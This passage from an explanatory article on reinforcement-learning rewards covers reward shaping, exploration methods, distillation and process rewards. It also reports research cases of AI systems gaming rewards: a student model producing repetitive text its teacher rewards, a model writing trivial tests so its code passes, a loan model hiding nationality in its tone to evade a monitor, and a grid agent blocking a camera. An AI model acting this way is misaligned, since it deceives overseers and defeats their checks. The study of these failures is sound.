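The bracketed term measures the agent's progress. The remaining term is positive whenever the potential is negative, so the agent earns a small bonus on every step, even if it only turns around or bumps into a wall. At γ = 0.99, these bonuses can add up to about 3 if the agent stays as far from the goal as it started for a full 324-step episode, compared with about 0.1 in a successful 20-step episode. Discounting cancels this difference over a whole episode, but PPO also learns from sums over shorter stretches.

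Because the potential is zero at the end of an episode, shaping also rewards the agent for stepping into lava, which takes it from a negative potential to 0. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential adds about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a good step forward. Early in training, the agent has not yet learned that dying is never optimal. The shaping rewards for the whole episode add up to the same total whether or not it dies, and only the goal gives the task reward.

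The table gives the results for LavaCrossing with the larger window. The learning-curve area is the average success rate over all of training, so an agent that learns sooner scores higher. Early deaths are the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava.

| Reward | Learning-curve area | Final success | Early deaths | Runs that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.56 | 76% | 22.5% | 1 of 10 |
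| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 61% | 53.3% | 3 of 10 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 93% | 28.9% | 0 of 10 |
| Naive bonus | 0.00 | 0% | 7.7% | 10 of 10 |

The shortest-path potential helped. Its advantage over the sparse reward was only just statistically significant here (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons), but it was clearer with the smaller window, at 0.79 against 0.44. After the earliest stage of training, agents with the sparse reward failed mostly because they never found the opening, whereas the shortest-path potential leads agents straight through it.

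The straight-line potential often leads agents to the lava. It gave no detectable benefit over the sparse reward and more than doubled early deaths. With the smaller window, early deaths rose from 18.7% under the sparse reward to 58.2% with the straight-line potential and 43.0% with the shortest-path potential. Adding a term that lowered the potential next to the lava did not help the agents learn faster.

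The naive bonus used the same distances as the straight-line potential, and none of its 20 runs across the two tasks learned anything. The agents went back and forth, much like the bicycle. An endless loop between two neighboring cells earns a return of up to about 2.0, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. These agents rarely died because they were not trying to cross the lava. This comparison is the study's strongest evidence for the potential-based form, since only the form of the reward differed.

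The results were less favorable in SimpleCrossing. With the larger window, the sparse reward already had a learning-curve area of 0.89, and neither potential improved on it. With the smaller window, the sparse reward reached 0.94 and every run learned. The straight-line potential lowered the area to 0.82, and with the shortest-path potential, three of the ten runs never learned. In almost every training episode of those three runs, the agent moved in loops until time ran out, which earned more undiscounted reward (2.5 to 2.8) than reaching the goal (about 2.1).

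The small bonus on every step can't be the whole explanation for the runs that never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested it by raising the potential by 1, which turned the bonus into a penalty, and two of the ten new runs still never learned. They suggest that the smaller window may make it harder for the agent to estimate values that depend on its position in the full grid. Their training program's automatic rescaling of rewards is another possible cause. They tested neither idea.

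The study used two small grids and one untuned PPO setup, so its numbers may not carry over to other tasks. The failures are still informative because the shaping followed the rules, including a zero potential at the goal and in the lava.

### How much the designer has to know

The shortest-path potential worked because a program with the full map had already solved the maze. The straight-line potential requires only the positions of the agent and the goal, but it was useless or harmful on these grids. The ideal potential is V*, and a designer who knew V* and the transitions could work out the best action in each state without reinforcement learning.

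Shaping can still be useful, because the designer may have information during training that the agent will lack later. The agents in the MiniGrid study never saw the map themselves and were tested on the task reward alone, yet those trained with the shortest-path potential crossed the lava more reliably. A simulator can often supply such information easily.

When no map exists, the designer needs another source of knowledge. Hounwanou and colleagues hoped to use a language model. When they asked a 14-billion-parameter model to plan 20 MiniGrid tasks, its plans covered only 55% of the subgoals in hand-written solutions. Scoring the agent's progress would also have taken about two calls to the model per step, which would have meant weeks of computing on their hardware. They switched the shaping off for their training runs, so they have not yet shown that it speeds up learning.

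## Keeping the reward sparse and improving the learner

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but someone has to supply a good potential. Many researchers prefer to leave the reward unchanged and improve the learning algorithm. In their view, a sparse reward describes the task correctly, and learning is slow because the agent explores badly or learns too little from each attempt.

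*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) separates the time needed to first reach the goal from the time needed to learn from reaching it, for tasks with one goal and deterministic transitions. If the untrained policy has a probability q of reaching the goal in an episode, the first success takes 1/q episodes on average. The agent must then work out the value of earlier states, which takes a number of passes proportional to the length of the shortest solution. An algorithm can therefore save time by raising q or by learning more from each episode.

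One way to raise q is to give the agent skills, which are ready-made sequences of actions that it can choose as a single action. Li and colleagues found that skills help exploration more than they help later learning. Skills can also make a task harder, because each one adds another option at every step.

### Novelty bonuses

Another way is to pay the agent for going somewhere new. The training program adds an exploration bonus i to the task reward. The simplest bonus depends on n(s), the number of visits so far to state s:

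i = 1/√n(s)

The first visit to a cell earns a bonus of 1, the hundredth earns 0.1 and the ten-thousandth earns 0.01. On the chain of cells, an agent that presses buttons at random spends most of its time near the start, so the bonus there soon shrinks. The largest remaining bonus is in the farthest cell the agent has reached.

A count bonus is not potential-based, so the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell does not cover it. Its safety comes from shrinking with each visit to a state, unlike the bonus that sent the bicycle in circles, which stayed the same on every lap. In an environment with S states, the bonuses from T steps add up to at most 2√(ST), so the average per step is at most 2√(S/T). On a ten-cell chain, this bound is about 0.006 after a million steps, while walking to the end over and over earns 0.11 per step. Once the bonus is negligible, the agent can still learn the best policy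 for the original reward. Before then, the best policy may be one that collects novelty bonuses.

Counting doesn't work when states hardly ever repeat, as with the screens of a video game. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with a prediction error. One neural network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers. A second network f̂ trains on the screens the agent has seen and tries to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the squared error:

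i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the agent keeps returning to them.

Earlier bonuses used the error in predicting the next screen, but an agent can collect such bonuses forever from anything random, such as a television showing static. This bonus instead uses the error in predicting the output of a random network. That network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the second network can learn to predict it.

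Burda and colleagues compared the two bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Their version of the game randomly repeated some of the agent's actions. The agent with the next-screen bonus eventually moved back and forth between two rooms, because it could not predict whether one more step would take it across the boundary. It scored 400, compared with 2,497 for PPO without any bonus and 8,152 for random network distillation. Agents that received only the novelty bonus consistently found more than half of the rooms.

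In practice, the bonus may not fade everywhere. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept pursuing novelty by interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, which would keep the bonus high.

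The bonus also did little to help with long-range planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors and pass up immediate rewards for opening easier doors, which it rarely did.

Later work has made novelty bonuses faster and more robust to noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases its bonus on learning progress. Its agent made progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

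### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, blame poor exploration on two failures. An agent may lose track of a promising place after exploring elsewhere, which they call detachment. It may also fail to get back there because it keeps trying random actions on the way, which they call derailment. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places and repeats a loop:

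1. Pick a state from the archive, favoring promising ones.
2. Go back to it without exploring on the way, usually by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there with random actions, for 100 steps in the Atari games.
4. Group similar states into cells and add any new cells to the archive. If the new route to an old cell is shorter or scores higher, keep it in place of the old route.

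Suppose an agent on a chain of 50 cells always returns to the farthest cell it has reached, and each random press from there has an even chance of moving it one cell farther. It needs about 98 returns to reach the end, instead of 49 correct presses in a row. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on this method, compares it to lighting up a house one room at a time.

The search produces only routes, and a stored route may fail if anything random happens along the way. A second phase therefore trains a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. Episodes begin near the end of a stored route, where success is likely, and the starting point moves back along the route as the agent improves. The reward in this phase contains no novelty bonus, so the policy isn't rewarded for playing with skulls.

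Ecoffet and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The only reward was for getting the object onto the right shelf. PPO never received it in a billion frames of training, and neither did an agent with a count bonus based on the same cells as Go-Explore's. Go-Explore used a fiftieth as many frames for its search, and after the second phase its policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

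Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, search without an archive. They run 128 copies of a game in four groups, and each copy takes mostly random actions in short bursts. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the state of the surviving copy in its group with the most points. Ties are broken by novelty, measured as the highest random-network-distillation error. When they removed the novelty measure, the search failed to complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

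The table shows how scores have risen on three games that are especially hard to explore. Go-Explore's scores are for the version without game-specific knowledge.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, game points only (2018) | 2,497 | 0 | 0 |
| Random network distillation (2018) | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| Go-Explore (2020) | 43,791 | 6,954 | 2,281 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |
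| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 | 1,187 |

When Ecoffet and colleagues defined Go-Explore's cells by features such as the room number and the keys held, the algorithm averaged 1,731,645 points on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record of 1.2 million. Games like this are therefore no longer out of reach, although Mhammedi and Cohan still call efficient exploration a major unsolved problem. Go-Explore's exploration took at most 600 million frames per run, far fewer than the 15 to 20 billion used to train the final policies.

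Much of both methods' efficiency comes from restoring saved states, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical with a physical robot. Go-Explore can instead train a policy to return to the chosen cell. That version scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge, again with hand-picked features.

Better exploration can also expose faults in the reward. Mhammedi and Cohan's search found an unknown bug in Montezuma's Revenge that lets the player trade a key for points without opening a door. The key eventually reappears, so the agent could repeat the trick forever, and they had to write a detector that treats it as a death. This exploit came from the game's own sparse score, without any shaping.

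### Relabeling failures as successes

Novelty bonuses and Go-Explore help an agent find its first success, while hindsight experience replay helps it learn from the failures before that success. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been farther to the right.

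The method trains one policy for many goals, with the current goal as an additional input. Suppose a robot has to push a box to point A but leaves it at point B:

1. The program stores every step of the attempt with goal A. The reward is −1 throughout, because the box never reached A.
2. It stores the same steps again with goal B and recalculates the rewards. The last step now counts as a success.
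3. The agent trains on both copies.

Relabeling the goal is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. It requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose. As the agent improves, its accidental results become more varied, so the relabeled goals gradually get harder.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried the method on a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent gets −1 per step until the string matches a target. A standard algorithm solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits. With hindsight replay, it solved strings of up to 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible states. They argue that a novelty bonus wouldn't help, because the agent already visits many different states and there are too many to search.

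*Hindsight Experience Replay* then used the simulated arm from FetchReach, with the same kind of sparse reward. The arm had to push a box to a target, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. DDPG alone, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, solved none of the three tasks. With a count bonus, it made some progress on sliding only. With hindsight replay, it solved all three almost perfectly, although sliding required better substitute goals. The best method was to use several states from later in the same attempt.

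The lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials on a physical arm, and in all five after retraining with small random errors added to the observations.

#### The comparison with shaped rewards

Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the sparse reward with several based on the object's distance from the target. Some were minus the distance after each step, or minus its square, and others were the reduction in distance. DDPG failed all three tasks with each of these rewards, with or without hindsight replay. Rescaling the distances did not help, nor did adding a term to draw the gripper toward the object.

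"Hindsight Experience Replay" gives two possible reasons why its agents failed to learn the tasks with shaped rewards. The shaped rewards depend on the box's distance from the goal throughout the episode, while success depends only on whether the box is close enough at the end. They also penalize pushing the box the wrong way, which an untrained agent often does. Some agents learned not to touch the box at all.

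This is good evidence that a plausible dense reward can be worse than a sparse one, but weaker evidence against shaping in general. The experiment used one algorithm and simple distance formulas, and it replaced the task reward instead of adding to it, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping did not apply. Andrychowicz and colleagues accept that, for any given task, some reward would make it easy, but they object that finding that reward may take about as much knowledge as programming the robot directly.

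#### Where relabeling fails

Relabeling requires a way to identify, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. Reaching this substitute goal must also teach the agent something about the real one. Both conditions hold for moving a box around a table. In chess, an agent could relabel a lost game as a success at reaching the final position, but practice at reaching lost positions would not teach it to win.

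The failures also have to differ, because if the arm never lifts the box, every relabeled goal is on the table. For the lifting task, Andrychowicz and colleagues recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box, and started half of the training episodes there. They later found that this starting state was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

### Demonstrations and pretraining

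That recorded state is a very small demonstration. A full demonstration can make the first success likely without changing the reward. If a person records a route through a game, training can start one step from the end, as Go-Explore's second phase does with routes it found itself. Burda and colleagues note that several earlier methods that used expert demonstrations had matched or beaten human experts at Montezuma's Revenge. Those methods benefited from a version of the game without randomness, where the agent could partly memorize the route.

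Language models get their starting knowledge from text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, then trains on example answers, and then starts reinforcement learning, where it typically gets only an outcome reward.

Without the earlier stages, a learner would almost never earn such a reward. A program that chose at random from 100,000 tokens would produce a given three-token answer once in 10¹⁵ attempts on average. R1-Zero already succeeded in about one attempt in six when reinforcement learning began, because pretraining had removed most of the need to explore.

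A pretrained model also brings its habits, which can include poor exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested language models in simulated households, science experiments and crafting tasks, where they had to find out how each environment worked. The models explored poorly by default, but did better after being trained to explore before acting. This weakness may fade in newer models. *Schema* (2026) lists scores on tests of unfamiliar environments from ARC Prize, which runs reasoning benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 0.4, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 30.2.

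### Scoring every token of the learner's own attempts

Even a model that often succeeds gets only one pass-or-fail result per attempt, however long the attempt is. On-policy distillation gives it a score for every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from an AI company, describes the procedure. A student model writes an answer. A stronger teacher model reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The score for token y, given the text h before it, is

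A = log π_teacher(y | h) − log π_student(y | h)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, the score is about −2.3, and if the two probabilities are equal, it is 0. Training makes tokens with low scores less likely.

In one example, the student treats a question about how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalize the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from the text before it.

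Training a student model to copy a teacher's answers also gives feedback on every token, but the student then learns only from situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake, it faces situations it wasn't trained on. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) attributes the efficiency of on-policy distillation to combining frequent feedback with the student's own attempts.

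On-policy distillation can save a lot of computation. Thinking Machines cites results from the developers of Qwen3, a Chinese model family. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised the same model's score to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines raised a model from 60% to 70% with 9 to 30 times less computation than it estimated would be needed to train the model to copy more of a teacher's answers. None of these figures includes the computation used to train the teacher.

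On-policy distillation only loosely fits the idea of leaving the objective alone, because it rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher. A correct answer helps only if the teacher assigns it high probability. In effect, the teacher supplies a dense reward, which resembles a process reward but scores tokens by their probability under the teacher instead of scoring steps by whether they are correct.

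#### The model as its own teacher

The most capable models have no stronger model to learn from, so *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses the model itself as the teacher, with extra information. The model attempts a problem, and the environment returns feedback, such as an error message or a failed test. The program then shows the model this feedback and recalculates the probability of each token in the original attempt. Tokens that have become less likely get a negative score. In one example, a model writes code to list the numbers up to n, and the feedback is that n itself should be left out. The negative scores point to the mistake, although the model hasn't seen a corrected version.

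Hübotter and colleagues compared self-distillation with an improved version of GRPO, the algorithm that trained R1-Zero by comparing attempts within a group. On programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with self-distillation and 41.2% with GRPO. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the environment returned only a score, self-distillation used a successful attempt from the same group as feedback. It scored 70.2% overall, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO did better on some tasks, including biology.

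GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or, as *Self-Distilled Reasoner* points out, all succeed. Error messages still carry information when every attempt fails. On very hard programming problems, which the starting model almost never solved in 64 attempts, self-distillation found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. Self-distillation depends on the model's ability to interpret the feedback, and larger models gained more from it.

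#### The teacher as a source of error

Thinking Machines calls the teacher's signal "unhackable", meaning that a student that closely matches the teacher is doing what the teacher considers likely. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* that this protection is limited. In a successful run, a small student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. In another run, with a different teacher and student, accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%. By the end, 99.4% of that student's answers hit the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive.

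Only 2.1% of the second teacher's own answers reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive, but it gave high scores to long, repetitive answers when the student wrote them. One likely reason is that once a text has started to repeat itself, the teacher assigns each further repetition a high probability. The student became very good at writing what the teacher scored highly, which makes this a case of reward hacking. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) identifies a related problem, in which the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable further into the student's text.

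Even the successful runs did not teach the students to solve new problems. Cui and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem, and up to 1,024 from the untrained student on problems that only a trained student had solved. After checking the solutions by hand, they found that the untrained student had solved 73 problems, including every one that the trained students solved, while the two trained students had solved 65 and 63. Distillation had made correct answers more frequent on problems that the untrained student could already solve.

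The collapse was partly avoidable. With the same teacher, leaving out every answer that hit the length limit reduced the repetition and raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points. Training the student on good example answers first also helped, because the student then produced fewer bad answers for the teacher to reward.

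## Rewarding the steps as well as the result

Process rewards, which score each step of an attempt, are another way to give a learner frequent feedback. Supporters argue both that step scores speed up learning and that they keep the learner's behavior understandable to the people who oversee it. Most of the research is on language models, where a step is a piece of reasoning, often one line long, or a tool call such as a web search.

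An outcome reward can slow learning because it gives every step in a solution the same credit or blame. Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution and makes its first mistake in step seven. An outcome reward makes all ten steps less likely, including the six good ones. In a correct solution, it makes every step more likely, even a wrong one that didn't affect the result. These errors average out over many attempts, but a reward that identified step seven as the mistake would need fewer attempts.

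To score steps automatically, researchers train a process reward model, usually a language model adapted to output scores. The main difficulty is finding labels to train it on.

### Human labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They used grade-school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. Annotators read the model's solutions and marked the first step with a major mistake. Steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels for 1,560 solutions.

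Uesato and colleagues trained a process reward model on these labels. During reinforcement learning, the language model generated 96 candidates for each step, and the program kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. The language model then learned to imitate the finished solutions. The table compares this method with two others that used only final answers as feedback. At test time, all three used a reward model to choose among 96 solutions.

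| Starting point | Feedback in reinforcement learning | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | Final answer only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Training on human-written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Training on human-written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

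The gap between 12.4% and 3.8% may not be due to step labels alone, because the two models also had different starting points. With the same starting point, a reward model trained only on final answers worked just as well as one trained on step labels. Its scores for individual steps agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to their dataset. The reasoning figures are also noisy. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake, and 22.8% if only one had to.

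In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) also collected step labels from human raters and trained their process reward model to prefer correct steps to incorrect or irrelevant ones. Human labels are expensive, so later researchers mostly looked for ways to produce step scores automatically.

### The change in the chance of success

A program can estimate how promising a partial solution is by having a model finish it several times. If five of eight completions reach the right answer, the estimated chance of success is 62.5%. Early automatic methods used this estimate as the score for the latest step, but a bad step from a promising position can then score higher than a good step from a poor one.

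Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed scoring a step by how much it changes the chance of success. Let p(s) be the probability that a chosen model, which they call the prover, reaches the right answer from the partial solution s. A step from s to s′ then scores

F(s, s′) = p(s′) − p(s)

This is potential-based shaping with Φ = p and γ = 1. Over a solution of n steps, the scores add up to p(sₙ) − p(s₀), because everything in between cancels. Once the solution is complete, p(sₙ) equals the outcome reward R, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the designer adds the step scores to R with a weight of α, the total reward is

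R + α(R − p(s₀)) = (1 + α)R − αp(s₀)

For a given problem and a fixed prover, p(s₀) is constant, so a correct solution always earns 1 + α more than a wrong one, and extra steps earn nothing. Grześ's rule requires the final potential to be zero. Here it is not, but this is harmless because the final potential equals the outcome reward.

The same cancellation limits how much the scores can help learning. If the algorithm credits each step with its own score and all later ones, a step taken from state s receives a total of R − p(s), and p(s) was fixed before the model chose the step. The scores can therefore make the updates less noisy, but on average the updates point in the same direction as with the outcome reward alone.

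Setlur and colleagues instead give each step the usual credit for the final result and add only that step's own score. The scores can then change what the model learns, but the guarantee for potential-based shaping no longer applies. The score still rewards a step that helps the prover but not the model in training.

The choice of prover therefore matters. If the prover is the model being trained, the average update is again the same as with outcome rewards alone. A very strong prover can succeed after almost any step, even one that only restates the question, so most steps score close to 0. Most steps also score close to 0 with a very weak prover, because it almost always fails.

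One way to get a prover of intermediate strength is to give the model several attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. If a step raises the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 10%, it raises the chance of at least one success in four attempts from about 18.5% to 34.4%, so the step's score is about 0.16 instead of 0.05.

These completions take a lot of computation. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), which proposes a kind of label that needs less computation, used eight completions for the ordinary estimate and another four from a separate prover for the version by Setlur and colleagues.

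### Scores from a model trained on outcomes

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids these completions by extracting step scores from a model trained only on outcomes. It starts with two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed. Training adjusts the other copy so that the following quantity is high for correct answers y and low for wrong ones:

v(y) = β log [π_trained(y) / π_ref(y)]

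The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so v(y) is a sum with one term per token. Each term serves as the score for its token:

r(yₜ) = β log [π_trained(yₜ | h) / π_ref(yₜ | h)]

h is the text before the token. With β = 0.05, a token that is twice as likely under the trained copy as under the reference scores about 0.035. The formula resembles the one for on-policy distillation, but the trained copy has learned from both correct and wrong answers and need not be a stronger model. Further training on step labels did not improve the trained copy.

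*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls such models implicit and lists several other ways to avoid step labels. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same log ratio to whole actions in multi-turn tasks and trains the scoring model on pairs of attempts at the same task.

Implicit scores are also differences of potentials, where the potential is the running total of the scores. But the total for a finished answer is v(y), the trained copy's estimate of whether the answer is correct. This estimate does not cancel, so its errors can change which answers earn the most reward.

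### Measured gains

Setlur and colleagues note that earlier automatic process reward models had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%, which raised doubts about their usefulness. They tested their own method on math problems, using Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Training with step scores raised final accuracy by more than 7% over reinforcement learning with outcome rewards only, and it reached that baseline's accuracy five to six times faster. The speedup is measured in training iterations, so it leaves out the compute used to train the process reward model.

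The models trained with step scores also solved more of the hardest problems, which the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to better exploration, because a useful step can earn credit even when the attempt fails.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, tested implicit scores in a method called PRIME. They trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with both outcome rewards and token scores, and compared it with a baseline trained by the same algorithm on outcome rewards only. PRIME reached the baseline's final training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 28% longer because the scoring model was also learning, so training was about twice as fast overall. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven math and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the baseline.

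Some of this gain may not come from scoring individual tokens. Cui, Yuan and colleagues also tried using the running total v(h) only as a baseline, which makes each token's credit R − v(h). This worked much less well than adding the token scores to the reward, which makes the credit R + v(y) − v(h). The better version differs only by adding v(y), a second estimate of the whole answer's quality. Because v(y) is the same for every token in an answer, the differences in credit between tokens are the same in both versions.

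#### Methods from 2026

*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates potentials without a process reward model. A language model makes eight attempts at the same task in a simulated household or online shop. For each situation the model encounters, the program averages the discounted rewards that followed across all eight attempts. This average is the situation's potential, and each action's score depends on how much the action raises or lowers the potential.

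A failed attempt can therefore contain actions that earn credit. In one task, the model had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. In one failed attempt, opening the cabinet raised the potential by 0.70, while a detour to a countertop lowered it by 0.20. An earlier method compared actions by the final results of the attempts they came from, and gave both actions the same negative score.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding these scores to the earlier method's comparison of actions raised success from 89.7% to 93.0% in the household tasks, and from 83.7% to 88.7% on unfamiliar tasks. HGPO, a competing method without potentials, scored 92.8% and 90.2% respectively. Zheng and colleagues report final success rates and don't claim faster learning. They don't claim the guarantee for potential-based shaping either, since they use the potentials to assign credit rather than adding them to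 the reward. If all eight attempts fail, the potentials contain no information about success.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores in that case. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every attempt in a group initially failed on 45.6% of the problems in one math dataset, so GRPO had nothing to learn from on those problems. VeriGate uses the ordinary outcome reward if some attempts succeed and others fail. If all of them fail, a process reward model scores the steps, and the algorithm favors steps followed by better-than-average scores.

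The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with outcome rewards | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant with outcome rewards | 26.6% |
| Step scores only | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures average the relative gains on each benchmark, so a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on one contest counts as an 84% gain. In percentage points, the average improvements over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6. Adding step scores to outcome rewards helped here, but replacing outcome rewards with them made the model worse.

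### Approving steps one at a time

Rewarding each step may also make an agent safer, whether or not it learns faster. An agent that learns from later rewards may find a long plan that scores well for reasons its overseer does not understand. If the agent is instead rewarded only for how good each step looks to the overseer, it gains nothing from such a plan.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this argument into a training method. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. MONA leaves later rewards out of the credit for an action, which consists only of

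r_immediate + r_approval

The first term is the task reward for the current step, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Leaving out later rewards is the same as setting γ to 0, so the overseer's approval is the only part of the reward from which the agent can learn to plan.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to earn the undeserved reward. They proved that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

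#### Three test environments

In the first experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the test cases for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem, and the code earned reward for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same rewards but did not let the reward for the code affect how the model learned to write tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

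In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English teacher than for a Welsh one, and scored above the maximum possible without knowing the nationality. The MONA model scored at about that maximum.

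The monitor may not have caused the hidden signaling. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still signaled through tone. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

The third test was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.01. The episode was supposed to end when the camera detected the first box entering the hole. An agent trained to plan far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. The approval scores used to train it came from a policy that already behaved correctly. When the researchers added enough noise to those scores, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to do the task well.

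#### Approval must not depend on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tried computing the approval from results. In the loan task, a fixed copy of the model decided on each rewritten application, and the rewrite earned approval if the decision was right. The model learned to signal nationality to the fixed copy, even though it still learned from one step at a time.

The best evidence that step rewards speed up learning comes from a different kind of score than the safety argument requires. The scores used by Setlur and colleagues, PRIME and PGPO all come from the outcomes of attempts, so they don't provide MONA's protection. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule out several automatic methods of this kind. Human judgments of each step can provide the protection, but in the word-problem experiment, human step labels gave no better final answers than a reward model trained on outcomes.

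#### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent doesn't learn good plans that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move looked like a mistake and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.

MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming test, the model could still write code that recognized the expected test cases and returned the stored answers. The overseer therefore has to divide the task into steps small enough to judge reliably. MONA is likely to reduce performance, so Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and suggested better monitoring first. They intended it for later systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

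A designer can compromise by letting the agent learn from the next few rewards instead of only the current one. In the grid test, a longer horizon generally improved performance but made blocking the camera more likely. The overseer can also get help predicting which actions will be useful, for example from a prediction market. But traders might notice that a rewritten loan application reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high score, which would lead the overseer to approve it.

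### The overseer's judgment becomes part of the objective

People who favor rewarding steps accept that this trains the agent to satisfy someone's idea of a good step. That idea cancels out of the total reward if the success chances are exact and later scores get full credit, but rewards based on human approval may not cancel. If an overseer gives an extra 0.1 for every careful-looking check, a solution with ten unnecessary checks earns an extra 1, as much as a correct answer.

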